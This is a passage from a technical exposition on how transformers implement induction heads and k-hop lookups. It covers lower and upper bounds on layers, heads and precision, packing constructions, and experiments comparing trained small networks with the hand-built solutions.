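The lower bound in the last column rests on an assumption. Rajaraman and colleagues suppose that in every layer before the last, the attention weights depend only on positions and not on the tokens. Both constructions above satisfy this. Let $H_\ell$ be the number of heads in layer $\ell$. They prove that the last of $L$ attention-only layers cannot be a $k$th-order induction head if

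$$\prod_{\ell=1}^{L-1} (H_\ell + 1) \le k - 2 .$$

With one head per layer, this excludes $L \le 1 + \log_2(k-2)$. With two layers, it excludes $k-3$ or fewer heads in the first.

A shorter version of their argument gives a slightly stronger bound. Let every token be $+1$ or $-1$. Let $x$ be the last $k$ tokens of the sequence and $y$ the $k$ tokens before position $i$, where $i$ comes before the last $k$ positions.

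1. In each early layer, information about a token either stays in the residual stream or passes through one of the heads. This gives $\prod (H_\ell+1)$ routes through the early layers. The attention weights are fixed, so each route contributes a fixed vector times a fixed weighted sum of tokens.
2. The route that stays in the stream throughout brings position $i$ only its own token. The key at $i$ therefore depends on $y$ through at most $r = \prod (H_\ell+1) - 1$ weighted sums.
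3. Hold all the other tokens fixed. The key at $i$ cannot depend on $x$, which comes later, so the score is $c(y) \cdot x$ plus terms without $x$. Here $c(y) = a + My$ for some fixed vector $a$ and a matrix $M$ of rank at most $r$.
4. For every $y$, the score must be highest at $x = y$ and nowhere else. This requires each coordinate of $c(y)$ to have the same sign as the corresponding coordinate of $y$.
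5. If $r < k$, some nonzero vector $z$ satisfies $z^{\top} M = 0$, so $z \cdot c(y) = z \cdot a$ for every $y$. But step 4 makes $z \cdot c(y)$ positive when $y$ has the signs of $z$ and negative when it has the opposite signs, which is a contradiction.

The early layers must therefore satisfy $\prod (H_\ell+1) \ge k+1$. A two-layer network needs at least $k$ heads in its first layer, and a network with one head per layer needs at least $1 + \log_2(k+1)$ layers. The construction with $k$ heads and the corrected logarithmic one meet these bounds exactly, so under the assumption neither can use fewer heads or layers.

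The bound concerns only networks that use a $k$th-order induction head, and Rajaraman and colleagues point out that a network might compute the conditional $k$-gram in some other way. The evidence for position-only attention is also mixed. In an attention-only network they trained on chains of order 1, the first layer's attention went almost entirely to the previous token and varied little across 100 test sequences. When they trained networks with two heads on order 2 and three heads on order 3, some heads' attention varied with the input. They attribute this to unfinished training.

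### Packing the context into one vector

A nonlinear step removes the limit, because the bound assumes that keys and queries are linear in the tokens. Rajaraman and colleagues use it to fit the whole context into a vector whose width does not grow with $k$. One head attends to several positions at once, with weights that triple at each step back. A bonus of $i \log 3$ for the position $i$ steps back achieves this, because softmax turns it into a factor of $3^i$. The two windows then become

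$$U_n = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} 3^i\, e(x_{n-i}), \qquad V_n = \sum_{i=1}^{k} 3^i\, e(x_{n-i}),$$

apart from constant factors, where $e(x)$ is the one-hot vector of token $x$. $U_n$ is the query's window and $V_n$ the key's. Each coordinate is a sum of distinct powers of 3 that mark the places where its token occurs, so the vector determines the context completely.

Dividing each packed vector by its length lets the dot product identify matching contexts. Without this step, a context can score higher against a different context than against itself. For $k = 2$, the context CA gives $e(A) + 3e(C)$ and the context CC gives $4e(C)$. The dot product of CA's vector with itself is $1 + 9 = 10$, but its dot product with CC's vector is 12, so a query for CA would score CC higher. After the division, CA scores 1 against itself and $3/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.95$ against CC. A context scores 1 only against itself,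 because two vectors of length 1 have a dot product of 1 only if they are equal, and the vectors for two different contexts never point in the same direction.

Layer normalization can do the division. It subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. If the network stores a negated copy of the vector beside it, the mean is zero, so layer normalization only divides by the vector's length, up to a constant. The negated copy doubles the embedding dimension, and the published dimensions don't include this doubling.

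The first construction of this kind has three layers with one head each. The first layer packs $U_n$, the second packs $V_n$, and the third compares them. The second layer does not use the first layer's result, so both heads can go in the same layer. *What One Cannot, Two Can* builds this version, with two heads in the first layer and one in the second.

### Two layers with one head each

Only one of the two windows has to come from attention. The same paper's main theorem uses a single first-layer head, which packs $V_n$, and lets the feed-forward layers compute $U_n$ from it by

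$$U_n = e(x_n) + V_n - 3^k\, e(x_{n-k}) .$$

This adds the current token and removes the oldest one. The current token is already in the stream, so the only problem is finding out which token is the oldest.

For $k = 2$, the head gives a quarter of its attention to the previous token and three quarters to the one before it. Its output is

$$\tfrac14\, e(x_{n-1}) + \tfrac34\, e(x_{n-2}) = \tfrac{1}{12} V_n .$$

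The oldest token has a share of 3/4, or of 1 if both tokens are the same, and any other token has at most 1/4. For general $k$, the share of the oldest token is always above

$$\frac{3^{k-1}}{1 + 3 + \dots + 3^{k-1}} \cdot \frac{3^k - 1}{3^k} = \frac23 ,$$

and the shares of the other tokens add up to less than 1/3. One hidden unit per vocabulary token can therefore subtract a threshold between these values and output zero if the result is negative. Only the unit for the oldest token stays positive, and normalization sets its value to 1, which gives $e(x_{n-2})$.

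At position 10 of ACABDACDCA, the head has packed $V_{10} = 3e(C) + 9e(D)$. The threshold identifies D, and the formula gives

$$U_{10} = e(A) + 3e(C) + 9e(D) - 9e(D) = e(A) + 3e(C),$$

the packed form of CA. The second-layer head compares this with $V_i$ at each position after scaling both to length 1.

| Position $i$ | Token | Two tokens before it | $V_i$ | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
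| 3 | A | AC | 9e(A) + 3e(C) | 0.6 |
| 4 | B | CA | 9e(C) + 3e(A) | 1.0 |
| 5 | D | AB | 9e(A) + 3e(B) | 0.3 |
| 6 | A | BD | 9e(B) + 3e(D) | 0.0 |
| 7 | C | DA | 9e(D) + 3e(A) | 0.1 |
| 8 | D | AC | 9e(A) + 3e(C) | 0.6 |
| 9 | C | CD | 9e(C) + 3e(D) | 0.9 |
| 10 | A | DC | 9e(D) + 3e(C) | 0.3 |

Position 4 is the only exact match, so with large enough scores the head returns B.

Without an exact match, the head would rely mostly on the oldest token in the context, which is usually the least informative. Position 9 scores 0.9 because its older token matches, while position 7 scores only 0.1 because only the A just before it matches. The construction with $k$ heads instead counts every matching token equally.

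Positions near the start need a correction. Position 2 has one predecessor, A, and its normalized vector is the same as the one for the context AA. The construction therefore has the first head output an extra number, which for $k=2$ is 7.5 at positions with two predecessors and 3 at a position with one. The second-layer score includes the product of this number at the two positions being compared, so incomplete contexts score much lower than complete ones.

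The embedding dimension is $6S+3$ for every $k$. Three coordinates are for position signals, and six slots of size $S$ hold the current token, the two windows, their normalized versions and the output. With 10 symbols and 1,000 positions, the network has about 99,000 parameters, compared with 123,000 for the three-layer version. Small one-layer networks fail even at $k = 1$, so a small network needs at least two attention layers.

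### What the feed-forward layers and normalization contribute

The construction puts three feed-forward layers, each with its own normalization, between the two attention layers, where a standard transformer has one feed-forward layer. A second version in *What One Cannot, Two Can* needs two feed-forward layers because it normalizes the queries and keys instead. That version leaves out the correction for early positions, so it has an error that shrinks as the sequence grows.

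One ordinary feed-forward layer is in fact enough if the network normalizes queries and keys. For a token with share $s$, two hidden units can compute

$$3\max(0,\ s - \tfrac13) - 3\max(0,\ s - \tfrac23),$$

which is 1 when $s \ge 2/3$ and 0 when $s \le 1/3$. This identifies the oldest token without any normalization, and the second layer's query matrix can do the addition and subtraction that produce $U_n$. The feed-forward layer then needs $2S$ hidden units.

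Rajaraman and colleagues conclude that layer normalization plays a critical role in networks of constant depth. The comparison needs some nonlinear step, but it could be a different one. If the key included an extra coordinate with the value $-\|v\|^2/2$, the score would be

$$u \cdot v - \tfrac12 \|v\|^2 = \tfrac12 \|u\|^2 - \tfrac12 \|u - v\|^2 ,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the two windows on a common scale. For a given query, this is highest when $v = u$. A feed-forward layer can compute the squared length, because each coordinate takes only a limited number of values. For $k = 2$ these are 0, 1/4, 3/4 and 1, and three hidden units per token reproduce their squares exactly. The number of values doubles with each additional token of context, so normalization is much cheaper for large $k$.

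Feed-forward layers can also change what counts as a match. Wang and colleagues consider heads that compare contexts by a general similarity function $g$, which might treat synonyms or even antonyms as related. They write $g(u, v)$ as a sum of products $\sigma_j \phi_j(u) \psi_j(v)$. The first feed-forward layer approximates the functions $\phi_j$ and $\psi_j$, and the dot product in the second attention layer adds up the products. Unlike the error bound for plain matching, the bound for this version grows with the sequence length, so longer sequences need a wider feed-forward layer.

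### The cost in precision

A context of $k$ tokens contains up to $k \log_2 S$ bits. If neither the width nor the number of heads grows with $k$, the precision must grow. *What One Cannot, Two Can* and Rajaraman and colleagues both state that a number of bits proportional to $\log T + k$ is enough for an error of order $1/T$.

The $k$ comes from contexts that are hard to tell apart. The hardest pair is a context of $k$ identical tokens and the same context with a different newest token. Their normalized scores differ by about $2/9^k$, so each extra token of context requires scores about nine times larger, or 3.2 more bits.

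| $k$ | Score gap in the hardest case | Scaling for 99% attention on one match among a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.051 | 360 |
| 4 | 0.00033 | 56,000 |
| 8 | 0.000000047 | 400 million |

At $k = 8$, the gap is smaller than the spacing between 32-bit numbers just below 1, so rounding errors can hide it. Most pairs of contexts are much farther apart, and a network can predict correctly on typical sequences long before it can do so on the worst ones.

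The next table compares the constructions for $k = 7$ and 100 tokens. The dimensions for the packed versions assume a normalization that only divides by length.

| Construction | Attention layers | Heads in total | Embedding dimension | Precision proportional to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head per context token | 2 | 8 | 908 | $\log T$ |
| Doubling windows | 4 | 4 | 904 | $\log T$ |
| Packed, three layers | 3 | 3 | 603 | $\log T + k$ |
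| Packed, two heads in the first layer | 2 | 3 | 603 | $\log T + k$ |
| Packed, one head per layer | 2 | 2 | 603 | $\log T + k$ |

For short contexts, the network with one head per context token is narrower than the packed versions. With $k = 2$, it has a dimension of only $4S+3$, uses no feed-forward layers and keeps a large gap between right and wrong scores.

### What small networks learned

Earlier experiments had suggested that two-layer networks need a number of heads proportional to $k$. Edelman and colleagues reported that their single-head networks did no better than bigram statistics on higher-order Markov chains. Rajaraman and colleagues trained for longer and got a different result. They used small networks modeled on GPT-2, with feed-forward layers, layer normalization and embedding dimensions between 16 and 64, and trained them for up to 25,000 steps on sequences from random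 Markov chains over two symbols.

With one head per layer, two-layer networks learned chains of order 4, and three-layer networks learned chains of order 8. These were the highest orders reported for each depth, but they may not be the limits. Both exceed the attention-only bound at those depths, which suggests that the networks used their nonlinear parts, although they might also have let early attention depend on the tokens. Chains over two symbols are the easiest case for packing, because the share of one symbol determines the share of the other and the whole context fits into one number.

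*What One Cannot, Two Can* provides more direct evidence from a two-layer network with one head per layer, trained on chains of order 3. The first layer's attention increased from one step back to three steps back and dropped to zero beyond that, as the packing construction requires. The second layer's attention was close to the ideal pattern for the conditional 3-gram. These attention patterns don't show whether the feed-forward layers recovered the second window by subtracting the oldest token.

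The same paper's proof that gradient descent finds the solution covers only $k = 1$. In that proof, training adjusts only the first layer's position scores and one number that sets how sharp the second layer's attention is, while the feed-forward part is correct from the start. Nobody has proved that training finds the packed solution for longer contexts.

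## Counting the layers needed for chains of lookups

Matching a longer context still takes only one lookup, so two attention layers can be enough for any context length. Other questions take several lookups, where the answer to one becomes the query for the next. To find the birthday of Chopin's father in a text, a reader must first find who the father was and then look up that person's birthday.

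### k-hop induction

In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford and colleagues define a version of induction with $k$ lookups in a row. For a sequence $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, let

$$\mathrm{find}^1(i) = \max\{\, j \le i : \sigma_{j-1} = \sigma_i \,\}, \qquad \mathrm{find}^k(i) = \mathrm{find}^1\bigl(\mathrm{find}^{k-1}(i)\bigr).$$

$\mathrm{find}^1(i)$ is the position just after the most recent earlier copy of the token at $i$. The $k$-hop answer is the token at $\mathrm{find}^k(i)$, or "no match" if some step has no earlier copy to match. With $k=1$, this is ordinary induction using the most recent match.

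Their example is the sequence baebcabebdea. The table gives the position that each token's chain reaches after one, two and four hops.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | b | a | e | b | c | a | b | e | b | d | e | a |
| 1 hop | – | – | – | 2 | – | 3 | 5 | 4 | 8 | – | 9 | 7 |
| 2 hops | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 2 | 4 | – | 8 | 5 |
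| 4 hops | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 2 | – |

The first hop goes from the final a to position 7, just after the a at position 6, so the 1-hop answer is b. The second hop starts at position 7 and looks only at earlier positions. The most recent b before position 7 is at position 4 and is followed by c, so the 2-hop answer is c. The second hop ignores the b at position 9, which is followed by d, because it comes after position 7.

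### Doubling the reach with each layer

A network that followed one link per layer would need $k+1$ layers, including the one that copies the previous token. Sanford and colleagues' construction needs far fewer, because all positions do their lookups in parallel and later layers can reuse the results.

1. The first layer copies the previous token to each position.
2. The second layer finds the match and stores its position number as well as its token, which fills the "1 hop" row.
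3. In the third layer, each position attends to the position whose number it has stored and reads the number stored there. Position 11 holds a 9, and position 9 holds an 8, so position 11 learns that two hops lead to position 8.
4. The fourth layer does the same with the 2-hop numbers. Position 11 goes to position 8 and reads a 2, which is where four hops lead.

A head can attend to a stored position $r$ by giving each position $j$ the score $2rj - j^2$, the same formula that finds the previous token in the two-layer construction with a constant dimension. One head per layer, a constant embedding dimension and a precision proportional to $\log N$ are enough, where $N$ is the sequence length. Heads can attend only to earlier positions, but this is not a problem because every hop leads backward.

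Sanford and colleagues put the depth at $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers. That is right when $k$ is a power of two, but for $k = 3$ it gives three layers, and the third layer reaches only two hops. To handle other values of $k$, the proof builds up a second stored number from the binary digits of $k$, and at each digit the head adds only half the hops that the digit stands for. The repair is to combine the longest available jump with a shorter one. For $k = 7$, the fourth layer can produce both the 3-hop and the 4-hop numbers, and the fifth layer goes four hops back and reads the 3-hop number there. The depth is then

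$$\lceil \log_2 k \rceil + 2 .$$

The networks that Sanford and colleagues trained fit this count. Four-layer networks did well up to 4 hops, five-layer networks up to 8, and six-layer networks up to 16. The published formula would allow 7 hops with four layers and 15 with five.

### The cycle conjecture

The evidence that a small network cannot do much better comes from the theory of parallel computing. In Massively Parallel Computation, an input too large for one machine is split among many. In each round, every machine can compute any function of the data in its memory, then send and receive no more data than that memory holds. An algorithm's complexity is the number of rounds it takes.

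Suppose the input is a list of edges that form either one cycle through $n$ points or two separate cycles through $n/2$ points each. The one-versus-two cycle conjecture is that machines with memory of order $n^{\delta}$, for some $\delta < 1$, need on the order of $\log n$ rounds to tell which. Doubling the distance followed along the edges in each round solves the problem in that many rounds, and nobody knows a faster way.

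To connect the conjecture to transformers, Sanford and colleagues first show that machines can simulate a transformer in a constant number of rounds per layer, provided the embedding dimension times the number of heads, $mH$, grows more slowly than $N$ raised to some power below 1. Each token and each pair of tokens gets its own machine. Other machines, arranged in trees, distribute the queries, keys and values and compute the softmax sums.

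Second, they turn the cycles into a $k$-hop problem with $k = n$. The protocol writes each edge between $u$ and $v$ as nine tokens:

$$\star\ \ u\ \ \dagger\ \ v\ \ u\ \ \dagger\ \ v\ \ \star\ \ \_$$

Two hops cross an edge. From a later copy of $u$, the first hop leads to the second $\dagger$, and the next hop leads to the token after the first $\dagger$, which is $v$. From a later copy of $v$, the two hops lead through $\star$ to $u$. The chain is then at the left end of the block. The nearest earlier copy of the same point belongs to that point's other edge, so the chain continues around the cycle.

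The sequence repeats the whole edge list $k/2$ times and ends in point 1. With six points, for example, six hops cross three edges. The chain returns to point 1 in two triangles and ends at the opposite point in a hexagon. A transformer that does $k$-hop induction can therefore tell the cases apart. If the conjecture holds, any such transformer with $mH = O(k^{1-\epsilon})$, for a constant $\epsilon > 0$, needs a depth of at least a constant times $\log k$.

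The edge list makes the sequence about $4.5k^2$ tokens long, so the argument covers chains of at most about 470 hops in a million tokens. More importantly, the theorem requires $k$ to grow like a fixed power of $N$, so it gives no limit for any fixed number of hops, including two.

The conjecture itself may be hard to prove. *Simulations between Strongly Sublinear MPC and Node-Capacitated Clique* (2025) reports that it is equivalent to the statement that some problem solvable with logarithmic memory needs at least a logarithmic number of rounds. The paper also notes that it is difficult to prove, without assuming a conjecture, that a problem needs more than a constant number of rounds.

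Depth must also grow with chain length under a different assumption, which most theorists expect to hold: that the circuit class TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) considers chains of relations among only five objects, where each relation rearranges the five. With a suitable set of relations, following a long chain is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. Fixed-depth transformers fall within TC⁰, a class of fixed-depth circuits that can count, so under this assumption no fixed number of layers is enough for all chain lengths. The tables are tiny, so the difficulty comes entirely from the length of the chain.

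### Two lookups in one layer

The limits for a single layer can be proved without a conjecture. The function-composition bound in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* concerns exactly two lookups, and its proof uses three people. Faye has a table of birthdays, Grace has a table of fathers, and Xavier has a person's name, which the other two also know. Faye and Grace may each send Xavier one message, and Grace's can be any length.

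The query depends only on the name, so Faye can send her share of the softmax sums for $H$ heads of dimension $d$ in $H(d+1)p$ bits, as Alice does in the INDEX proof. Grace sends her share too, and Xavier finishes the computation. But Faye does not know whose birthday Xavier needs, so her message must contain her whole table, which takes $n \log_2 n$ bits for $n$ entries with $n$ possible values.

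The theorem also bounds how often a smaller network answers wrongly. If the message is $R$ bits shorter than the information in the table, the network gets at least a fraction $R/(3n \log_2 n)$ of random questions wrong. With one head, 128 dimensions, 32-bit numbers and a table of 1,000 entries, Faye's message has 4,128 bits and the table contains 9,966, so at least 19.5% of the answers are wrong. This assumes that 32 bits per number are enough for the message. With the more cautious 128 bits per number from the INDEX proof, the bound applies only from about 1,560 entries.

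Smeared keys and paired inputs let a small single layer do ordinary induction, which takes one lookup, but not two chained lookups when a fixed token separates the two tables. In that case every key and value still depends on only one table, so the earlier proof still applies.

*Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) proves the theorem mentioned earlier, that small layers fail at this task even with unlimited precision. The proof fixes $x = 1$, so the first table's first entry becomes a pointer into the second table. The task is then a list lookup in which the position number comes before the list.

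With a linear readout, a single layer also needs at least $k$ heads for $k$ hops, as mentioned earlier. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* proves this by writing parity as a chain of lookups. For two bits, the sequence is a, the first bit, b, the opposite of the first bit, ?, then a or b according to the second bit, and a final ?. If the bits are 1 and 0, this is

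$$a\ \ 1\ \ b\ \ 0\ \ ?\ \ a\ \ ?$$

The first hop leads to a, and the second leads to 1, which is the parity. If the second bit were 1, the chain would pass through b and end at 0. Since no token depends on more than one bit, the bound for parity also applies here. The best one-layer constructions that the paper mentions use a number of heads that grows exponentially with $k$. For 16 hops, the logarithmic construction needs six heads, one in each of its six layers.

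### Why two parties cannot handle a second layer

Alice and Bob can simulate one layer with little communication because they need the attention output at only one position. In a two-layer network, the second layer uses the first layer's output at every position, and each of those outputs depends on tokens from both people. Repeating the one-layer protocol for every position would take more bits than sending the input, because a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 16 bits, fewer than a single head's output usually takes at one position.

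The string equality example showed that a cleverer protocol would not solve the problem in general. Bhattamishra and colleagues also constructed two-layer networks of logarithmic size for set disjointness. The stronger one-layer bound for averaging induction came from set disjointness, so that argument cannot extend to two layers either.

Lower bounds are also hard to prove when positions can attend in both directions, as they do in encoders. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) shows that proving a lower bound of order $n^{\epsilon}$ on the size of such networks would imply a breakthrough on threshold circuits, whose gates check whether a weighted sum exceeds a limit. Kozachinskiy describes a similar barrier for any fixed number of softmax layers. Chen and colleagues avoid this obstacle by using the rule that a language model's positions attend only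 backward.

### A task that takes one layer per step

Their task is a chain with instructions. Think of a route through towns where, at each step, a table lists where every turn from every town leads. The prompt gives the tables first, with the one for the last step at the front, and the list of turns to take at the end. In symbols, the network must compute

$$i_1 = f_1(i_0), \qquad i_2 = f_2(w_1, i_1), \qquad \dots, \qquad i_L = f_L(w_{L-1}, i_{L-1}),$$

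where the functions $f_\ell$ are the tables and $w_1, \dots, w_{L-1}$ the turns.

Doubling fails here because a position in a table cannot attend to the turns, which come later in the prompt. In $k$-hop induction, each position can compute its next hop in advance. Here, a table position would have to compute an answer for every possible turn, and the number of answers multiplies with each step. Only the end of the prompt can attend to all the turns, and it can follow one step per layer. An encoder's table positions can attend to the turns, so an encoder of depth proportional to $\log L$ is enough.

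Chen and colleagues prove that $L$ layers cannot do this task when

$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}},$$

for $L$ up to roughly $\log \log n$, while $L+1$ layers can do it with a size that grows only like a power of $\log n$. They assume no conjecture.

The proof replaces Alice and Bob with a line of $L+2$ players, one for each part of the prompt. In each of $L$ rounds, players with later parts send what they know to those with earlier parts, who reply and then forget what they were told. This models a causal network, in which no information passes from later positions to earlier ones. A reply may contain at most $2Hdp$ bits for each token that the later player holds. The tables for later steps are much longer than those for earlier steps, so a reply can describe only a small part of a long table.

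After each round, the proof keeps a large set of possible tables that would all have produced the same replies for any choice of the remaining inputs from another large set. After the last round, many versions of the final table must lead to the same answer, even though the chain could still arrive at many different entries. These two facts conflict because fixing 100 entries, each with 1,000 possible values, leaves only one table in $1000^{100}$, far fewer than the proof has kept.

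The exponent makes the bound weak at practical sizes. For $L = 2$ it is $1/256$, so one head with 128 dimensions and 32-bit numbers is guaranteed to fail only on prompts of more than $10^{924}$ tokens. The theorem proves that the gap between $L$ and $L+1$ layers exists and grows like a power of $n$, but it does not explain failures on prompts of ordinary length. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) uses the same communication model to bound the width of fixed-depth transformers on a related task of repeated index lookups.

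### Depth in other networks

Whether logarithmic depth is enough depends on how a network moves information. Sanford and colleagues prove that recurrent networks with $L$ layers and width $m$ need either $L \ge k$ or $m$ at least proportional to $N/k^6$. The proof uses pointer chasing, in which each of $k$ players holds one table in a chain and the players speak in an unhelpful order. They get similar bounds for attention that uses low-rank approximations to save computation. A single attention layer that writes out intermediate tokens before answering must either write at least $k$ of them or be large. These bounds weaken quickly as $k$ grows, because $k^6$ is already about 17 million for 16 hops.

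*On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) improves the dependence on chain length for state-space models. To compose $K$ functions on $N$ values with $L$ layers, where $K \ge L+3$ and $K - L$ is odd, the state dimension $d$ and the precision $p$ must satisfy

$$d^2 p = \Omega\!\left(\frac{N}{(L+1)K^2}\right).$$

With $K+1$ layers, a one-dimensional state and precision proportional to $\log N$ are enough. For these models, depth must therefore grow with the number of steps.

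Fast attention can keep the advantage, however. *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) describes a variant, the ANNA-transformer, that does $k$-hop induction with depth proportional to $\log k$ and a width that grows more slowly than $N$.

*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) proves that for every depth there is a problem that transformers whose precision stays fixed as the input grows can solve with one more layer but not without it. The proof uses C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs match these transformers layer by layer and move information only by counting how many earlier positions have some property.

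C-RASP is a poor guide to induction, which needs attention that depends on content. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, prove that C-RASP programs need exponential size for a retrieval task that softmax attention does efficiently. They also trained small transformers on $k$-hop induction, which C-RASP predicts to be hard, and the networks worked on longer sequences than they were trained on. The parallel-computation model correctly predicts that a fixed number of hops is easy.

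### The count for a fixed number of hops

For short chains, the upper and lower bounds match in only some cases. With smeared keys, one layer does the first hop and each further layer doubles the number of hops, so two small layers can do two hops. The composition bound rules out doing this with one small layer, so two is the exact minimum. An ordinary transformer uses an extra layer to copy the previous token, so it needs two layers for one hop. The doubling construction uses three layers for two hops, but the composition bound rules out only one, so these bounds do not settle whether two layers are enough.

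These theorems do not settle whether a small ordinary network could do two hops with two layers. More generally, *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* noted in 2025 that proving a depth bound for plain $k$-hop lookup appeared to be an open problem. Existing proofs either restricted the attention patterns or, like that of Chen and colleagues, used a harder task.

Ordinary induction requires one composition, and longer chains of lookups require more. Each new layer can double the number of hops, so a chain of 1,000 lookups takes 12 layers, instead of the 1,001 it would take if each layer added only one hop.

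## Comparing the constructions with trained transformers

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training may find different weights or none that work. To compare a trained network with the hand-built solution, researchers look at where its heads attend, compare its weight matrices with the predicted ones, and hold parts of it fixed to see whether the rest can still learn. Small two-layer transformers match the predictions on most of these tests. The theorems about how training reaches this solution are weaker than the constructions because they fix much of the network in advance.

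### Where the heads attend

An attention map shows, for every position, the weights it gives to itself and earlier positions. The construction predicts that first-layer weights fall on the previous position and that second-layer weights fall on tokens that came after earlier copies of the current token. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, use a score for each pattern. If $a_{t,s}$ is the weight that position $t$ gives to position $s$, the scores are

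$$\text{previous-token score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=2}^{T+1} a_{t,t-1}, \qquad \text{induction score} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} a_{K+t,\,t+1}.$$

The previous-token score covers a context of $T$ tokens and one query token. The induction score uses a test sequence of $K$ random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and averages the attention weight from each repeated token to the token after its first occurrence. A perfect head scores 1.

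An untrained head spreads its attention almost evenly, so its previous-token score is about $(\ln T)/T$. This is close to zero for long contexts, but for $T = 8$ the exact value is 0.34, so a middling score on a short context is weak evidence that a head has learned to attend to the previous token.

These scores measure which tokens a head attends to, but not how it computes its weights or what it copies. For example, the first layer of the order-3 network in *What One Cannot, Two Can* gave more weight to older tokens within the context, as the packing construction requires. The construction uses weights of 1/13, 3/13 and 9/13, but weights of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 also increase with age and give every context a different sum. The attention map therefore supports packing but doesn't confirm that the weights increase by a factor of three.

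Rajaraman and colleagues compared attention maps across sequences to test whether attention depends only on position, as their lower bound for attention-only networks assumes. The assumption held up well for chains of order 1 and less well for higher orders.

Researchers can also fit a probe, a simple readout trained to recover a piece of information from a network's internal vectors. In the construction of Wang and colleagues, the vector at each position after the first layer consists of the current token and the previous one, so a probe should be able to recover both. Wang and colleagues report that a probing experiment supports their construction. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the vectors, and later layers may not use it.

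### Scoring the weight matrices

Bietti and colleagues test the weights themselves. Their memory view predicts which pairs each matrix should store. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of pairs $(i, j)$ in which the input vector $u_i$ should retrieve the output vector $v_j$. The recall of a trained matrix $\hat{W}$ is

$$R(\hat{W}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|} \sum_{(i,j) \in \mathcal{M}} \mathbb{1}\Bigl\{ \arg\max_{j'}\ v_{j'}^{\top} \hat{W} u_i = j \Bigr\}.$$

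The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the correct output scores highest and 0 otherwise, so $R$ is the share of pairs that the matrix recalls correctly. $W_O^2$ should map each of 65 characters to its own output vector, and a random matrix would recall about 1.5% of these pairs. $W_K^1$ should link every position to the one before it. If it had stored its pairs only up to position 64 out of 256, its recall would be about 25%, so Bietti and colleagues also measure its recall over early positions alone.

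A network can have high recall and still predict badly. For example, dividing every entry of an attention matrix by 1,000 leaves its recall unchanged but makes its attention almost uniform. Recall is also computed on one input vector at a time, whereas the inputs inside the network are sums of several vectors. For the two attention matrices, the formula as written ranks the queries for a given key, while softmax ranks the keys for a given query.

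The feed-forward matrix $W_F$ should store a whole distribution for each character, so recall doesn't suit it. Bietti and colleagues instead compute the distribution that $W_F$ would predict on its own and measure its distance from the true bigram probabilities $\pi_b$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} d_{\mathrm{KL}}\Bigl(\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U W_F\, w_E(k)\bigr),\ \pi_b(\cdot \mid k)\Bigr).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. This average weights all characters equally, so a rare capital letter counts as much as an "e".

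After training with random triggers, the predicted pairs had the highest scores in all three matrices of the induction head. In $W_K^1$, pairs for late positions were weaker than the others. In $W_K^2$, the weaker pairs seemed to belong to characters that rarely act as triggers, such as capital letters. The pairs in $W_O^2$ were almost equally strong, as one would expect when every character is equally likely to be an output.

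### Freezing parts in turn

Bietti and colleagues trained the induction head alone to see which matrices depend on which. They removed the feed-forward layer, computed the loss only on outputs that the network could predict from the sequence, and froze some matrices at their random starting values for the first 300 steps.

While $W_O^2$ was frozen at random values, the two attention matrices learned nothing. The gradient strengthens attention to a position if doing so would raise the score of the correct token. A random $W_O^2$ maps the attended token to an arbitrary output, so attending to the right position raises that score no more than attending to any other.

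$W_O^2$ doesn't depend on the attention matrices in the same way. With both of them frozen and attention nearly uniform, it still learned the right pairs, because the average that the second head returns always includes the correct token. But the network's predictions remained poor, because that average doesn't identify which token followed the trigger.

The attention matrix $W_K^2$ was easier to learn with $W_K^1$ frozen than the reverse. A frozen first layer still adds a little of every earlier token to each position, so the position after a trigger already contains a trace of the trigger for $W_K^2$ to match. If $W_K^2$ is random, sharper attention in the first layer barely changes the prediction. Training both matrices together worked better than training either one first, possibly because improving one strengthens the signal for learning the other.

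The network therefore learns from the output backward. Accuracy can stay low while recall is already rising because the prediction needs all three matrices, and the network learns the first-layer matrix last.

### Training all the parts together

When Bietti and colleagues restored the feed-forward layer and computed the loss on every token, the network learned the ordinary bigrams first. The recall of $W_O^2$ also rose early, but predictions after triggers improved only a little until recall in the attention matrices rose too.

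Later in training, the recall of $W_O^2$ and the match between $W_F$ and the bigram table both worsened slightly. Bietti and colleagues suggest that the two matrices begin to compete. $W_F$ receives the induction head's output and can use it to improve predictions, for example by helping to tell a trigger from an ordinary repeated character. The hand-built memories describe the network less accurately at this stage than earlier because they assign each job to one matrix, while a trained network can divide a job between two. The network's predictions are no worse.

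The data also affect how fast the induction head forms. Learning was slower when sequences had fewer triggers, when the fixed triggers were rare characters, and when triggers were random instead of fixed. Based on the recall measures, Bietti and colleagues attribute the delays with fewer or rarer triggers to $W_O^2$, which gets fewer examples of outputs to learn from, and the delay with random triggers to the attention matrices, which must store more possible triggers.

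In another experiment, the triggers' outputs were drawn from bigram statistics during training instead of uniformly. The network then did worse on unusual outputs, while a network trained on uniform outputs did well on both common and unusual ones. When the output is a character that often follows the trigger anyway, the feed-forward layer can predict it, so the induction head has little to learn from.

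### The Gaussian match-and-copy benchmark

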